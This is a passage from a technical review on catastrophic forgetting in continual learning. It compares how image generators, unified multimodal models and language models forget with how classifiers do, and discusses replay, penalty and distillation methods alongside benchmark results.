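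Another 2026 comparison, *Generative versus Discriminative Approaches for Class-Incremental Learning of EMG Signals*, found less forgetting in generative classifiers of muscle signals than in discriminative ones. Because these generative models are classifiers, the finding does not extend to models that produce samples.

### One multimodal model, six tasks

Newer models can both answer questions about pictures and generate pictures, so the two kinds of learning can be compared within a single network. In *Continual-NExT*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, SEED-X, on six tasks in turn using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Without further protection against forgetting, the score for visual question answering fell from 59.68 percent just after training on that task to 18.40 percent after all six. For generating pictures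 from captions, the CLIP score, which measures similarity between picture and caption, fell only from 31.18 to 30.60.

The CLIP score started at 19.76 in the untrained model and reached 31.24 with joint training, so a fall of 0.58 is small even on its own narrow scale. Dividing each task's loss by what the model had gained from training on it makes the six tasks easier to compare:

| Task, in training order | Before training | Just after | At the end | Share of gain lost |
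|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about photographs | 26.6 | 59.7 | 18.4 | 125% |
| Naming ImageNet objects | 28.4 | 65.2 | 61.0 | 11% |
| Pictures from captions | 19.8 | 31.2 | 30.6 | 5% |
| Questions about book covers | 13.8 | 41.2 | 19.4 | 80% |
| Locating an object | 25.5 | 66.6 | 32.7 | 83% |
| Editing pictures | 58.8 | 91.3 | 91.3 | last task |

Image generation retained the most performance, but naming ImageNet objects, the task closest to ordinary classification, came second. The large losses were in tasks that require a longer or more varied answer. The gap between 18.40 and 30.60 is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that forgetting differs between predicting labels and generating images.

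Much of the drop in question-answering accuracy was also reversible. Accuracy on photographs fell to 20.10 percent after the ImageNet task, recovered to 50.26 percent after the model trained on questions about book covers, and then fell again. Since training on a different kind of picture brought the knowledge back, the model cannot have erased it. Qiao and colleagues used another model to sort the errors, and attributed 9.07 of the 20.36 points of average forgetting to answers that did not follow the instruction. Such an answer counts as wrong even if the model still understands the picture, while the CLIP score has no similarly strict requirement.

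The CLIP score may also be too insensitive to detect a loss. Qiao and colleagues compared eight training methods, whose final accuracy on questions about photographs ranged from 18.40 to 45.42 percent. The same methods' final CLIP scores for generated pictures all lay between 30.42 and 31.44. Either every method protected generation almost perfectly, or the score does not distinguish good protection from poor. The score also does not measure how varied the pictures are.

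Task order also matters. The model learned five more tasks after the questions about photographs but only three more after caption-to-picture generation, and it learned the other image-producing task last. Qiao and colleagues reversed the order for their own method, which trains separate LoRA matrices for text and images. The average for the two image-producing tasks fell from 61.32 to 56.45, and the average for the four text tasks rose from 43.71 to 46.07. Image generation's apparent resistance to forgetting is therefore partly due to its place in the sequence.

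### Unified models that lose more on the image side

Other experiments on unified models, which both answer questions and produce images, have had less favourable results for generation. Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025) found in *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models* that training on a series of question-answering tasks reduced the quality of generated images as well as accuracy on the earlier questions. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four unified models in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* and concluded that generation is markedly more fragile than understanding.

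Each of the four models trained on seven understanding tasks in turn, six of question answering and one of captioning. Average backward transfer ranged from −4.7 points for BAGEL to −10.4 for Chameleon. In a separate sequence, each model learned to draw 19 specific subjects, such as a person or pet, from six to ten photographs of each. An automatic judge rated how well each picture matched its description on a scale from 0 to 1. By the end of the sequence, the score for the first subject had fallen from 0.46 to 0.06 in Chameleon and from 0.81 to 0.09 in BAGEL. It fell by 84 to 90 percent across the four models.

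This result shows that the CLIP score can stay nearly flat despite severe forgetting. In Chameleon, the CLIP similarity between picture and prompt fell only from 0.21 to 0.18 while the judge's score collapsed. The CLIP score was probably less sensitive here than it would be with the ordinary captions in *Continual-NExT*, because the prompts were short and contained an invented name for the subject, which CLIP cannot interpret.

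The comparison between understanding and generation is less secure. Training continued with eighteen more subjects after the first one, but with at most six more tasks after any understanding task. The understanding figure is an average over tasks, while the generation figure covers only the first subject, which had the longest time to be forgotten. Each subject also had at most ten photographs, whereas the understanding tasks had large training sets.

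Wang and colleagues offer an explanation that depends little on the type of output. They propose that models first lose whatever they learned most recently, after their original training. Training on the seven understanding tasks did little harm to general image generation, which the models had learned in their original training. Chameleon's score fell from 87.2 to 81.4 out of 100, and those of two other models moved by less than 0.2. The understanding tasks that had improved most also lost most. In Chameleon, three tasks that had each gained roughly 45 points lost between 11.5 and 18.3. The explanation would help reconcile the two studies, because SEED-X could already generate pictures before its six tasks began, while none of the four models could have drawn a stranger's pet beforehand.

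Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training*, come closer to a fair comparison because they measure distributions for both text and images. They use perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token) for text and CMMD (a distance between two sets of images, computed from their CLIP features) for images. They trained the unified model Janus-Pro-7B on Welsh text, then anime-style images, then medical text, reusing the same LoRA matrices throughout.

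Training on the pictures raised perplexity on general English from 12.2 to 229.8. Because both values were measured on the same text, the logarithm of their ratio, 2.9 nats per token, is the rise in forward KL divergence. Accuracy moved only from 47.7 to 47.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and from 87.0 to 87.3 percent on yes-or-no questions about pictures. As in the two-class example, the distribution changed greatly with little effect on accuracy. When asked to continue an English sentence, the model now produced only blank space. The test format helps explain why accuracy changed so little, since the benchmarks compare only the likelihoods of the answers on offer, and probability that moves to other tokens is not counted.

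The protection has limits. When the order of the two text tasks was reversed, the same picture training raised perplexity to 1,950 and did reduce accuracy, to 44.0 percent on MMLU and 81.9 percent on the questions about pictures.

The anime style survived later text training fairly well. In one task order, the model had lost 18 percent of its gain in CMMD by the end, and all of its gain in Welsh. In the other, it had lost 36 percent of its gain in CMMD and more than half of its gain in medical text. But two training runs followed each of those text tasks and only one followed the pictures, and a share of CMMD is not equivalent to a share of log-likelihood.

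The lopsided damage does not show that text is inherently more fragile than images. In a model that predicts both as tokens, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, write the two losses as the same cross-entropy. For one small step of gradient descent on the image loss, the text loss changes by

ΔL_text ≈ −η g_text · g_image,

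where η is the learning rate and the g terms are the gradients of the two losses. Swapping the two tasks leaves the product unchanged. From the same starting point, a small step on text therefore harms images exactly as much as a small step on images harms text, provided that each loss is reported in the form used for training. Any asymmetry has to come from the accumulation of many steps, from different training settings or from the way researchers score the outputs.

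### The experiment that would settle the question

A fair test would train one architecture on one sequence of tasks, both as a classifier and as a generative model, and compute the same divergence on both kinds of output. The data could be five-task CIFAR-10. A fixed encoder, trained beforehand on unrelated images, would turn each image into a series of tokens. Two copies of the network would start from the same weights. One would learn to predict the label from the image tokens, and the other would learn to predict the tokens. Both would use cross-entropy, see the same examples in the same order and take the same number of steps.

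The average negative log-likelihood on held-out pictures, which tracks forward KL divergence up to a constant, would then provide a common measure. For task j, let L_0j be its value before any training, L_jj its value just after the network learns the task, and L_Tj its value at the end. The share of the gain that the network has lost is

φ_j = (L_Tj − L_jj) / (L_0j − L_jj).

The unknown constant cancels in both differences. A φ of 0 means that the network lost nothing, 1 means that it lost everything it had gained, and a value above 1 means that it ended up worse than before it trained. For example, perplexity on the Welsh text was 40.7 in the original model, 9.56 after training on that text and 4,634 after training on the anime pictures, so φ is ln(4,634/9.56) / ln(40.7/9.56), or about 4.3. After the final run, φ was 1.0.

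Unlike accuracy, which cannot fall below zero, this measure sets no limit on how much forgetting a classifier can show. Suppose a ten-way classifier starts by guessing, learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on images of airplanes, and ends by giving it 0.0001. Its loss goes from 2.30 nats to 0.11 and then to 9.21, so φ is about 4.1. If a generator forgot more than this classifier, its φ could be higher still.

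Fine detail can dominate likelihood, as it did in Zając and colleagues' diffusion models, so likelihood alone would not be enough. With a visual autoregressive model, which predicts coarse tokens before fine ones, researchers could report φ separately at each level of detail. They would also need to draw samples and check each class's share and the variety within it, because a likelihood test on real pictures can miss changes in either.

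The two networks should receive equivalent information about the task. A classifier that must choose among all ten classes is comparable to a generator that receives no label. Telling the classifier which pair of classes to consider is comparable to telling the generator which pair to draw from. Testing both conditions would show how much of each network's decline in performance comes from confusion between tasks or wrong class proportions, and how much comes from damage within a task.

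Every task should appear in every position in the training sequence. With five tasks, five orders are enough, each starting one task later than the last and wrapping around at the end. Each order needs several runs from different starting weights. Training both networks on the tasks in sequence, with no protection against forgetting, would test whether generators forget more than classifiers. Repeating the sequence with the same number of replayed examples for both networks would test whether forgetting is harder to prevent in generators.

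The learning rate is still a problem, because a rate that suits one objective may be too high or too low for the other. When Colasurdo and colleagues repeated their anime training at a fifth of the original rate, perplexity on Welsh rose to 669 instead of 4,634, but the model learned much less of the style. Researchers would therefore have to train each network at several rates and compare forgetting between runs that had learned their new tasks about equally well. They could measure this learning as the share of the log-likelihood gap between the untrained network and joint training that each run closed.

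## Experiments on image generators that learn classes in sequence

The published experiments on image generators are narrower than that proposed test. They measure how badly a generator forgets when the goal is to preserve the images it can produce, and whether remedies built for classifiers still help. In 2017 researchers trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on handwritten digits in sequence. A GAN pairs a generator with a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. A year later Lesort and colleagues compared several generators and remedies. Some combinations worked on digits and clothing, but sequential training on CIFAR-10 was unstable.

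### Twelve methods on the same generators

Later studies used such different models and scores that their results were hard to compare, and in 2024 Zhang and colleagues designed the CLoG benchmark to fix this. They ran twelve training methods, including naive fine-tuning and joint training, on a GAN and a diffusion model, and averaged most results over five orders of the classes. In seven of the eight benchmarks the generator receives a class label. The score is FID, measured on each task separately. These are some of the results for the diffusion model, with MNIST and CIFAR-10 each split into five pairs of classes:

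| Method | MNIST, final FID | CIFAR-10, final FID | CIFAR-10, FID just after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 5.6 | 30.2 | – |
| Naive fine-tuning | 115.5 | 115.6 | 30.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 158.2 | 127.1 | 31.3 |
| Memory aware synapses | 137.3 | 124.3 | 123.5 |
| Replay of 200 stored images | 28.6 | 132.1 | 57.0 |
| Generative replay | 90.3 | 73.2 | 29.4 |
| A separate model for each task | 4.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 |

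The last column follows from the reported forgetting rates. The model can forget only four of the five tasks, so subtracting four fifths of the forgetting rate from the final average gives the average just after learning. The naively trained model learned each pair of classes about as well as joint training did, but then forgot almost everything.

Only methods that gave each task its own parameters came close to joint training on both datasets. C-LoRA trains the whole network on the first task and adds a small set of LoRA matrices for each later one, which takes less storage than separate models. It reached 9.5 on MNIST and 60.1 on CIFAR-10.

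### Penalties that protect the wrong directions

Elastic weight consolidation and memory aware synapses both penalise changes to parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. With elastic weight consolidation, the model learned new tasks as well as it did under naive fine-tuning, but forgot them just as thoroughly. With memory aware synapses, it forgot very little because it learned almost nothing after the first task. Zhang and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 10,000 and found the penalties no better overall than naive training.

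Wang and colleagues found a reason specific to diffusion models. Elastic weight consolidation adds the penalty

(w/2)(θ − θ*)ᵀ F (θ − θ*),

where θ* holds the parameters after the earlier task, w is a weight, and F is the Fisher information matrix. In practice F is the average of ggᵀ over training examples, where g is the gradient of the loss on one example. The full matrix has as many entries as the square of the number of parameters, so nearly all implementations keep only its diagonal, which treats every parameter as independent of the rest.

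A diffusion model violates that assumption at high noise levels. When a picture is almost entirely noise, the best estimate of the noise is close to a rescaled copy of the input, whatever the picture was. Every example pushes the parameters along nearly the same line, so F is close to rank 1, meaning that a single direction accounts for almost all of it. Wang and colleagues checked this on a diffusion model for digits small enough to compute the whole matrix. At step 700 of 1,000, the second-largest eigenvalue was 2.2 percent of the largest. At every noise level they tested, approximating F by its diagonal gave a relative error near 1, about as bad as replacing F with zeros.

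Suppose a network has n parameters and every gradient points in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Raising all the parameters by 1 should incur a penalty of n², but the diagonal penalty is only n. Raising half of them by 1 and lowering the other half by 1 should incur no penalty, but the diagonal penalty is still n. With the 37 million parameters of the CLoG model for CIFAR-10, the diagonal penalty for the harmful change would be 37 million times too small.

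The proposed replacement uses the average gradient μ and a constant c:

(w/2) c (μ · (θ − θ*))².

The rank-1 penalty needs no more storage than the diagonal one, but on its own it hardly helped. On CIFAR-10 the final FID was 120.0 with the rank-1 penalty and 128.6 with the diagonal one, against 23.3 for joint training. On MNIST the rank-1 version was slightly worse. A poor approximation of F therefore cannot be the main reason for the failure. Wang and colleagues suggest that the parameter values that suit the old and new tasks lie in separate regions. If so, no penalty for leaving the first region can lead to values that suit both.

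### The same remedies on a classifier

Zhang and colleagues say penalties failed because generative models are complex. The digit experiments of van de Ven and colleagues make this doubtful, because the same penalty also did little for a small classifier that had to choose among all ten digits. It closed only about 1 percent of the gap between naive and joint training.

When the test supplied the task, elastic weight consolidation closed about 96 percent of the gap between training a classifier in sequence and training it jointly. This is the fairer comparison, because the CLoG generators received a class label. On MNIST, the same penalty raised the diffusion model's FID from 115.5 to 158.2, further from joint training, which is some evidence that penalties carry over poorly from classifiers to generators. The kind of generator matters too, since the penalty helped the GAN a little. It lowered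 the GAN's FID from 61.0 to 54.7, about a third of the way to the 41.2 reached by joint training.

Replaying stored images transferred better on the digits. Replaying 200 images closed 79 percent of the diffusion model's gap. In van de Ven and colleagues' ten-way test, replaying 100 images per digit closed 88 percent of the classifier's gap.

These comparisons are loose because the networks, training schedules and scores all differ. The naively trained classifier also had only 15 points to recover when it was given the task identity. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on the sequences their generators learned, and few others have done so. Their results show that protecting a generator from forgetting is difficult, but not that it is more difficult than protecting a classifier.

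### When stored images make things worse

Replaying stored images is one of the most reliable ways to reduce forgetting in classifiers, but on CIFAR-10 it gave both the diffusion model and the GAN a worse final FID than using no remedy. Replay raised the diffusion model's FID from 115.6 to 132.1 and the GAN's from 103.3 to 236.4.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the network sees the few stored images so often that they become easier to learn than the new data. It then reproduces those images with little variety and has trouble learning anything else. Their results fit this explanation. The GAN's images showed severe mode collapse, and the diffusion model's average FID on each new CIFAR-10 task, measured just after learning it, was worse with stored replay (57.0) than without it (30.0).

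The theory of learning distributions also suggests that stored examples that are enough for a classifier may not be enough for a generator.

Storing more images did not help in a test on CIFAR-10, where the final FID stayed between 133 and 139 as the number stored rose from 20 to 400. However, 400 images are only 1 percent of the 40,000 in the first four tasks. In a later experiment by Palma and colleagues, replaying stored microscope images protected the generator well enough to match joint training, with an FID of 12.2 against 12.3.

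Storing 200 images improved the diffusion model's results on birds and flowers but worsened them on cars, so the size of the store does not explain everything. Each car task has only about 600 training images, which makes the store comparatively large.

### Similar classes and pretrained models

The bird and car benchmarks also show that a generator may forget little when successive tasks are similar. With naive fine-tuning, the diffusion model had a forgetting rate of 107 on CIFAR-10, 7 on birds and less than 2 on cars. The GAN's forgetting rate on cars was −32, so learning new car models improved its pictures of the old ones.

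On these data, training a separate diffusion model for each group of cars gave much worse results than fine-tuning one model on the groups in sequence. The separate models had an average FID of 202.2 (lower is better), compared with 42.8 for naive fine-tuning and 28.0 for joint training. Six hundred pictures are too few to train a generator from scratch, and separate models cannot share what they learn about cars in general. The result is consistent with the explanation from 3D reconstruction that tasks interfere less when their outputs are similar.

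Large text-to-image models start with broad general knowledge and often forget only mildly. In the eighth CLoG benchmark, Stable Diffusion learned five personal objects from five photographs each. With Custom Diffusion, average similarity to the photographs and the prompt ended at 79.6 for naive fine-tuning, 80.1 for elastic weight consolidation and 80.3 for joint training. The elastic weight consolidation penalty had failed on generators trained from scratch, but it apparently worked here. But the differences are tiny, and Zhang and colleagues observed that the model trained with this penalty had almost entirely lost a toy bear's colour and blue hat by the fifth task.

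*Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting and Mode Collapse in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Latent Replay* reports much more severe forgetting for a similar sequence of five objects. After naive fine-tuning on all five, generated pictures of the first object, a dog, had a similarity of 63.6 percent to its photographs and a diversity score of 1.13, compared with 84.3 percent and 1.68 after joint training. Pretraining therefore does not guarantee mild forgetting. The two studies used different training methods and scoring, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

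The thesis also tested how best to use 30 megabytes of memory. Ten stored images raised the dog's similarity only to 65.6 percent. The same space held 480 compressed codes from the model's own image encoder, and replaying these at random raised similarity to 77.6 percent and diversity to 1.66. With a store of the same size, replaying the codes most similar to the current training images led to more average forgetting than naive fine-tuning (18.5 points against 16.2). Replay apparently has to cover the old material broadly, which codes chosen for their similarity to the new task fail to do.

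Newer methods handle much longer sequences. *Continual Concept Personalization in Diffusion Models via Residual-Space Adaptation* (October 2026) describes teaching Stable Diffusion 101 concepts one after another without replay. Before learning each concept, the method records the inputs to every layer it adapts and finds the directions that earlier concepts have not used. The new LoRA matrices respond only to those directions, so they should have little effect on earlier concepts. After all 101 concepts, the average similarity between generated pictures and the photographs was 0.650, and average forgetting was −0.0001.

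Ordinary, unprotected LoRA training ended at 0.639 after forgetting 0.037, so its average just after learning each concept was 0.676. The protected model averaged only 0.650 at that point. The protection therefore prevented forgetting partly by limiting what the model learned, and the net gain was about 0.01. The score also cannot detect mode collapse. Even so, the result clearly shows that generators do not necessarily forget catastrophically over long sequences.

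### Generative replay

Where storing old data is impossible, a generator can produce its own replay material. The method, called generative replay, dates from 2017, when its inventors used it to protect a classifier and the quality of the pictures was secondary. It can also protect the generator itself:

1. Train the generator on the first task.
2. When a new task arrives, freeze a copy of the generator.
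3. Draw part of each training batch from the frozen copy and the rest from the new data.
4. Train the generator on the mixed batch with its usual loss.
5. Freeze the updated generator for the next task and discard the older copy.

The copy is imperfect, and the new generator learns its mistakes as if they were features of real pictures. At the next task, this generator supplies the replay material and adds mistakes of its own. With a perfect copy, replay would be almost as good as keeping the old data.

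Suppose each copy produces pictures with 95 percent of the spread in the data it learned from. A sequence of five tasks has four updates, so the first task is copied four times, and the final generator learns it from pictures with 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, of the original spread. The second task is copied three times and keeps 86 percent. The earliest tasks lose the most spread, even though no new task has overwritten them.

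Modern generators have an additional source of error in the sampling procedure. Palma and colleagues worked mainly with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The network learns a velocity b_t(x) for each point x and each time t, and following the velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 carries random noise to a picture. A computer has to follow them in a finite number of steps. In the CIFAR-10 experiments there were 20 steps, and each one left the point slightly off the true path. If the step size is h, the standard bound on the error at time t is

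(Mh/2L)(e^{Lt} − 1),

where M limits how sharply the path curves and L limits how quickly the velocity changes from one point to another. The bound grows with t, and a finished picture is at t = 1, where it is largest.

On a ring of five clusters, a generator trained with generative replay still produced all five, but in uneven proportions. The distance between its samples and a balanced set tended to increase as it learned more tasks, but was still at least a hundred times smaller than with naive fine-tuning.

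### Using the old model as a teacher

Generative distillation, the method of Masip and colleagues, changes what the new model learns from a replayed picture. The frozen copy still generates a picture, and the method adds a random amount of noise to it. The new model then learns to match the frozen copy's prediction of that noise, instead of predicting the actual noise as in ordinary generative replay. Flaws in the picture therefore affect only the inputs on which the two models are compared. The frozen copy's prediction is the right target for any such input, because the aim is to preserve the copy's behaviour.

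Trajectory replay, which Palma and colleagues introduced in October 2026, does not generate finished pictures at all. It chooses a random time t, starts from noise and follows the frozen model's velocities only as far as t. The new model learns to match the frozen model's velocity at the point reached. A second term in the loss trains it on the new data in the usual way. With weight λ on the first term and 1 − λ on the second, the best possible velocity at each point is

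v_t(x) = [λ p_t(x) b_t(x) + (1 − λ) p′_t(x) b′_t(x)] / [λ p_t(x) + (1 − λ) p′_t(x)],

where p_t and b_t are the density and velocity for the old tasks, and p′_t and b′_t are those for the new one. Where the old material is three times as dense as the new and λ is one half, the old velocity gets three quarters of the weight. Palma and colleagues prove that following these averaged velocities produces exactly the mixture of old and new data that minimises the weighted forward KL divergence.

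Stopping early also reduces the sampling error and the computation needed. For L = 5, the error bound averaged over random stopping times is 19 percent of the bound for a finished picture. On CIFAR-10, each replayed point requires 11.5 evaluations of the frozen network on average, compared with 20 for a finished picture.

On the ring, with weights chosen to give every task an equal share, trajectory replay put close to 20 percent of the samples in each cluster, and its error stayed roughly level as tasks accumulated. On CIFAR-10, Palma and colleagues trained unconditional generators on five tasks and reported both FID, here on all the classes pooled, and class-mass error:

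| Method | FID | Class-mass error (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 25.9 | 0.10 |
| Diffusion, naive fine-tuning | 53.6 | 1.10 |
| Diffusion, generative replay | 84.3 | 0.59 |
| Diffusion, generative distillation | 38.5 | 0.23 |
| Flow matching, naive fine-tuning | 51.2 | 1.19 |
| Flow matching, generative replay, equal shares | 92.4 | 0.74 |
| Flow matching, generative replay, tuned weights | 43.3 | 0.50 |
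| Flow matching, trajectory replay, equal shares | 38.6 | 0.24 |
| Flow matching, trajectory replay, tuned weights | 31.4 | 0.27 |

For the diffusion model, generative replay gave a much worse FID than naive fine-tuning but roughly halved the class-mass error. The naively fine-tuned model generated mostly its latest classes, with fairly good quality, while the model trained with replay retained more of the old classes but produced worse images. Which model forgot less depends on whether the user cares more about class coverage or image quality.

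Zhang and colleagues found the opposite order on the same dataset, with FIDs of 73.2 for generative replay and 115.6 for naive training. The scoring probably explains much of this. They requested pictures by class and scored each task separately, so a good picture of a truck in response to the label "airplane" counted heavily against the naive model, whereas a pooled score would treat it as a good picture.

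Trajectory replay with tuned weights closed 78 percent of the FID gap between naive flow matching and joint training. However, to tune λ, Palma and colleagues trained a model for each candidate value at every update and compared the models on held-out real pictures from all the tasks so far. A developer who could not keep any old data could not do this. The equal-shares version needs no such pictures. Its FID was no better than distillation's on CIFAR-10 (38.6 against 38.5), but it was better on Fashion-MNIST (22.1 against 25.5) and on a hundred ImageNet classes (70.4 against 85.5).

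Another test supports the sampling-error explanation. Palma and colleagues replaced the 20-step sampler with a network that jumps to the required time in a single step, which is faster but less accurate. With equal shares, the FID of generative replay on CIFAR-10 rose from 92.4 to 180.2, while that of trajectory replay changed little, from 38.6 to 36.8.

### Penalties and replay together

Combining distillation with a penalty gave better results than either alone, provided that the penalty used the rank-1 matrix. Wang and colleagues tested the combinations on CIFAR-10 in five tasks and on small versions of the thousand ImageNet classes in twenty:

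| Method | CIFAR-10, final FID | CIFAR-10, forgetting | ImageNet, final FID | ImageNet, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 23.3 | – | 11.7 | – |
| Rank-1 penalty alone | 120.0 | 77.4 | 74.3 | 41.3 |
| Distillation alone | 61.2 | 16.6 | 69.0 | 46.2 |
| Distillation and diagonal penalty | 72.6 | 17.9 | 73.8 | 25.8 |
| Distillation and rank-1 penalty | 50.5 | 7.4 | 48.5 | 15.2 |

Wang and colleagues reason that distillation moves the parameters toward values that suit both old and new tasks, and that the penalty can then keep them there. The diagonal penalty made the final FID worse on both datasets, which is consistent with it mainly restricting harmless changes.

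On ImageNet, the rank-1 penalty reduced forgetting by 31 points but improved the final FID by only about 20. Subtracting forgetting from final FID gives the average FID just after learning, which was about 23 with distillation alone and 33 with the penalty added. The penalty therefore made the model learn new classes less well, the same trade-off between learning and retention as in the personalisation experiment. Even the best combination had an FID of 48.5, compared with 11.7 for joint training.

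### Microscope images with the same content

A different kind of sequence changed the ranking of the methods. Palma and colleagues used fluorescence microscope images of one human cell line in which researchers had switched off various genes. There were three tasks, each a batch of images from a different experiment. All three covered the same 1,071 genetic changes, and only the staining and imaging conditions differed. The generator knew which batch to imitate. The table gives the final FID for each batch and for all three pooled, with equal shares in the two rows for replay of generated material:

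| Method | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 29.7 | 19.9 | 26.6 | 12.3 |
| Naive fine-tuning | 36.0 | 83.0 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| Generative distillation | 80.9 | 82.1 | 42.0 | 46.4 |
| Generative replay | 70.9 | 26.8 | 27.7 | 22.2 |
| Trajectory replay | 40.5 | 23.1 | 28.6 | 17.2 |

Under naive fine-tuning, FID on the first batch rose to about 97 after the second task, then fell after the third only because the third batch happens to look like the first. Measuring FID only at the end would have hidden most of this forgetting and made fine-tuning seem to preserve the first batch better than any of the replay methods.

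Among earlier methods that stored no old data, distillation was the strongest on photographs, but here it did worse than training without any measure against forgetting. Part of the reason may be that distillation used a diffusion model while the other methods used flow matching. It was much worse even on the newest batch, which the model had no time to forget. There was no naively trained diffusion model for comparison, so it is unknown how much of the gap is due to distillation. The result is still evidence against assuming that a method's ranking on CIFAR-10 will hold on other data.

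Most of the gap between generative and trajectory replay is in the first batch, the only one that went through two rounds of replay. This is expected if copying errors accumulate.

### Where replay meets model collapse

Deterioration through repeated copying is better known as model collapse. In the formula given in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, the training data at round t are

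D_t = (1 − s_t) D_0 + s_t p_t,

where D_0 is the real data, p_t is the current model's output and s_t is the synthetic share. Each round loses a little of what was rare in the one before. Common patterns take up more of the output, unusual ones disappear and variety declines.

The review lists three sources of error. A finite sample may miss rare cases, the model may be unable to represent the distribution, and training may not find the best parameters. Even a large sample can miss rare cases. Wang and colleagues generated 1,300 replay pictures per ImageNet class. A pose that appears in one picture in a thousand would have a 27 percent chance of being missing from such a set, and a model trained only on a set without the pose might never produce it again.

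Catastrophic forgetting comes from training on a new task, and it can happen even when every training example is real. In model collapse, a model deteriorates by training repeatedly on its own pictures, which can happen without a new task or new classes.

Generative replay combines the two settings. The new data in each batch are real but come from other classes. Once the CIFAR-10 generator has moved on from airplanes, every airplane it trains on is synthetic, so s_t is 1 for that class in every later round. According to the review, collapse is inevitable when training uses only synthetic data, and the usual protection is to keep enough real data in the mixture. Generative replay is designed for cases where no real data from the old classes are available, so it can't use this protection. It reduces forgetting by repeatedly training the generator on synthetic samples of those classes, which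 is also the process that causes collapse.

The CIFAR-10 results appear to show this trade-off. After naive fine-tuning, the diffusion model produced acceptable images of too few classes, which is characteristic of forgetting. With generative replay, it kept more classes but produced worse images, as would be expected from repeatedly training on generated images. Running the same replay loop without adding new classes would show how much of the loss of image quality comes from this repeated copying alone.

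Distillation and trajectory replay weaken the loop because the new model learns from the old model's predictions instead of its finished pictures. But each new model still inherits its predecessor's errors, and Palma and colleagues acknowledge that these may compound over long sequences. Their sequences had at most five tasks. In the twenty-task ImageNet experiment, the average FID of distillation alone levelled off between about the sixth and eleventh tasks and then climbed, and pictures of early classes became steadily noisier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulated from earlier replay. Adding the rank-1 penalty slowed the deterioration but did not stop it.

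## Evidence from language models

A language model generates text through repeated classification. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary, selects one and adds it to the text. Researchers also mostly measure its forgetting as they would a classifier's, by comparing accuracy on sets of questions before and after further training. Because language models generate output but are mostly scored like classifiers, they can help show how much of the apparent difference in forgetting between generative models and classifiers comes from the type of output and how much from the scoring method.

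### Small changes over a long answer

Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and the model always has two plausible choices for the next one, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Fine-tuning changes these to 0.7 and 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.023 nats per token. Over 200 tokens, this adds up to 4.5 nats, so a typical answer from the original model becomes about 90 times less likely. The effective number of different answers (the exponential of the entropy) falls by a factor of about 250,000. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, still produces the same answer as before.

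Conversely, a small increase in loss can change a language model's answer, because greedy decoding in effect gives the model a decision boundary at every token. If two tokens are almost tied at 0.51 and 0.49, swapping their probabilities raises the expected loss by only 0.0008 nats, but greedy decoding then picks the other token, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the same addition rule to bound how much performance a model can lose on an old task. The change in expected reward is at most B√(HD/2), where B is the range of the reward, H is the number of tokens and D is the average divergence per token on the old task. With rewards from 0 to 1, the example above gives a bound of 1.5, which is more than the largest possible loss of 1. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 percentage points would require a divergence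 below 0.0001 nats per token.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They used the same prompts for both methods, trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL left the benchmark scores nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them substantially.

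The best predictor of forgetting they found was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over prompts from the new task. A developer can compute this without any old data. For the language models, a quadratic curve based on this divergence explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting.

In a smaller experiment with hundreds of training runs, the figure was 96 percent. A simple network first learned to label pictures of clothing and handwritten digits, and was then trained further on the digits alone. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so "2" was an acceptable label for a picture of a 4. Changes in the network's weights explained only 34 to 58 percent of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing, and changes in its internal activations explained 52 to 55 percent.

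Shenfeld and colleagues designed this task to resemble text generation, where many different answers can be right, but the network is still a classifier. The relation between forgetting and distance from the starting point is strongest on this task, so it gives no reason to expect a generator to forget more than a classifier that has moved equally far.

The parity task also shows why RL tends to change a network's output distribution less than SFT does. Suppose the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 for a picture of a 4, and each odd digit 0.04. Discarding the wrong labels and rescaling the rest gives each even digit 0.2. The divergence of the new distribution from the old one is ln(0.2/0.16), or 0.22 nats. If SFT instead teaches the network to label every even digit "0", the divergence is ln(1/0.16), or 1.83 nats, even though both networks are 100 percent accurate.

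Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct distribution nearest the starting point, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet. The theorem uses the distance from the new distribution to the old one, but the best predictor of forgetting is the distance from the old distribution to the new one. This difference hardly mattered in the parity experiment, where the distance used in the theorem still explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting.

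The source of the training answers affects forgetting more than the algorithm does. A network trained by SFT on the labels closest to its original predictions forgot even less than one trained with RL. On the chemistry task, a simplified form of RL that only reinforced correct answers retained about as much as the full method. A method that also learned from wrong answers, but used only answers the model hadn't generated itself, forgot about as much as SFT.

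### Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives

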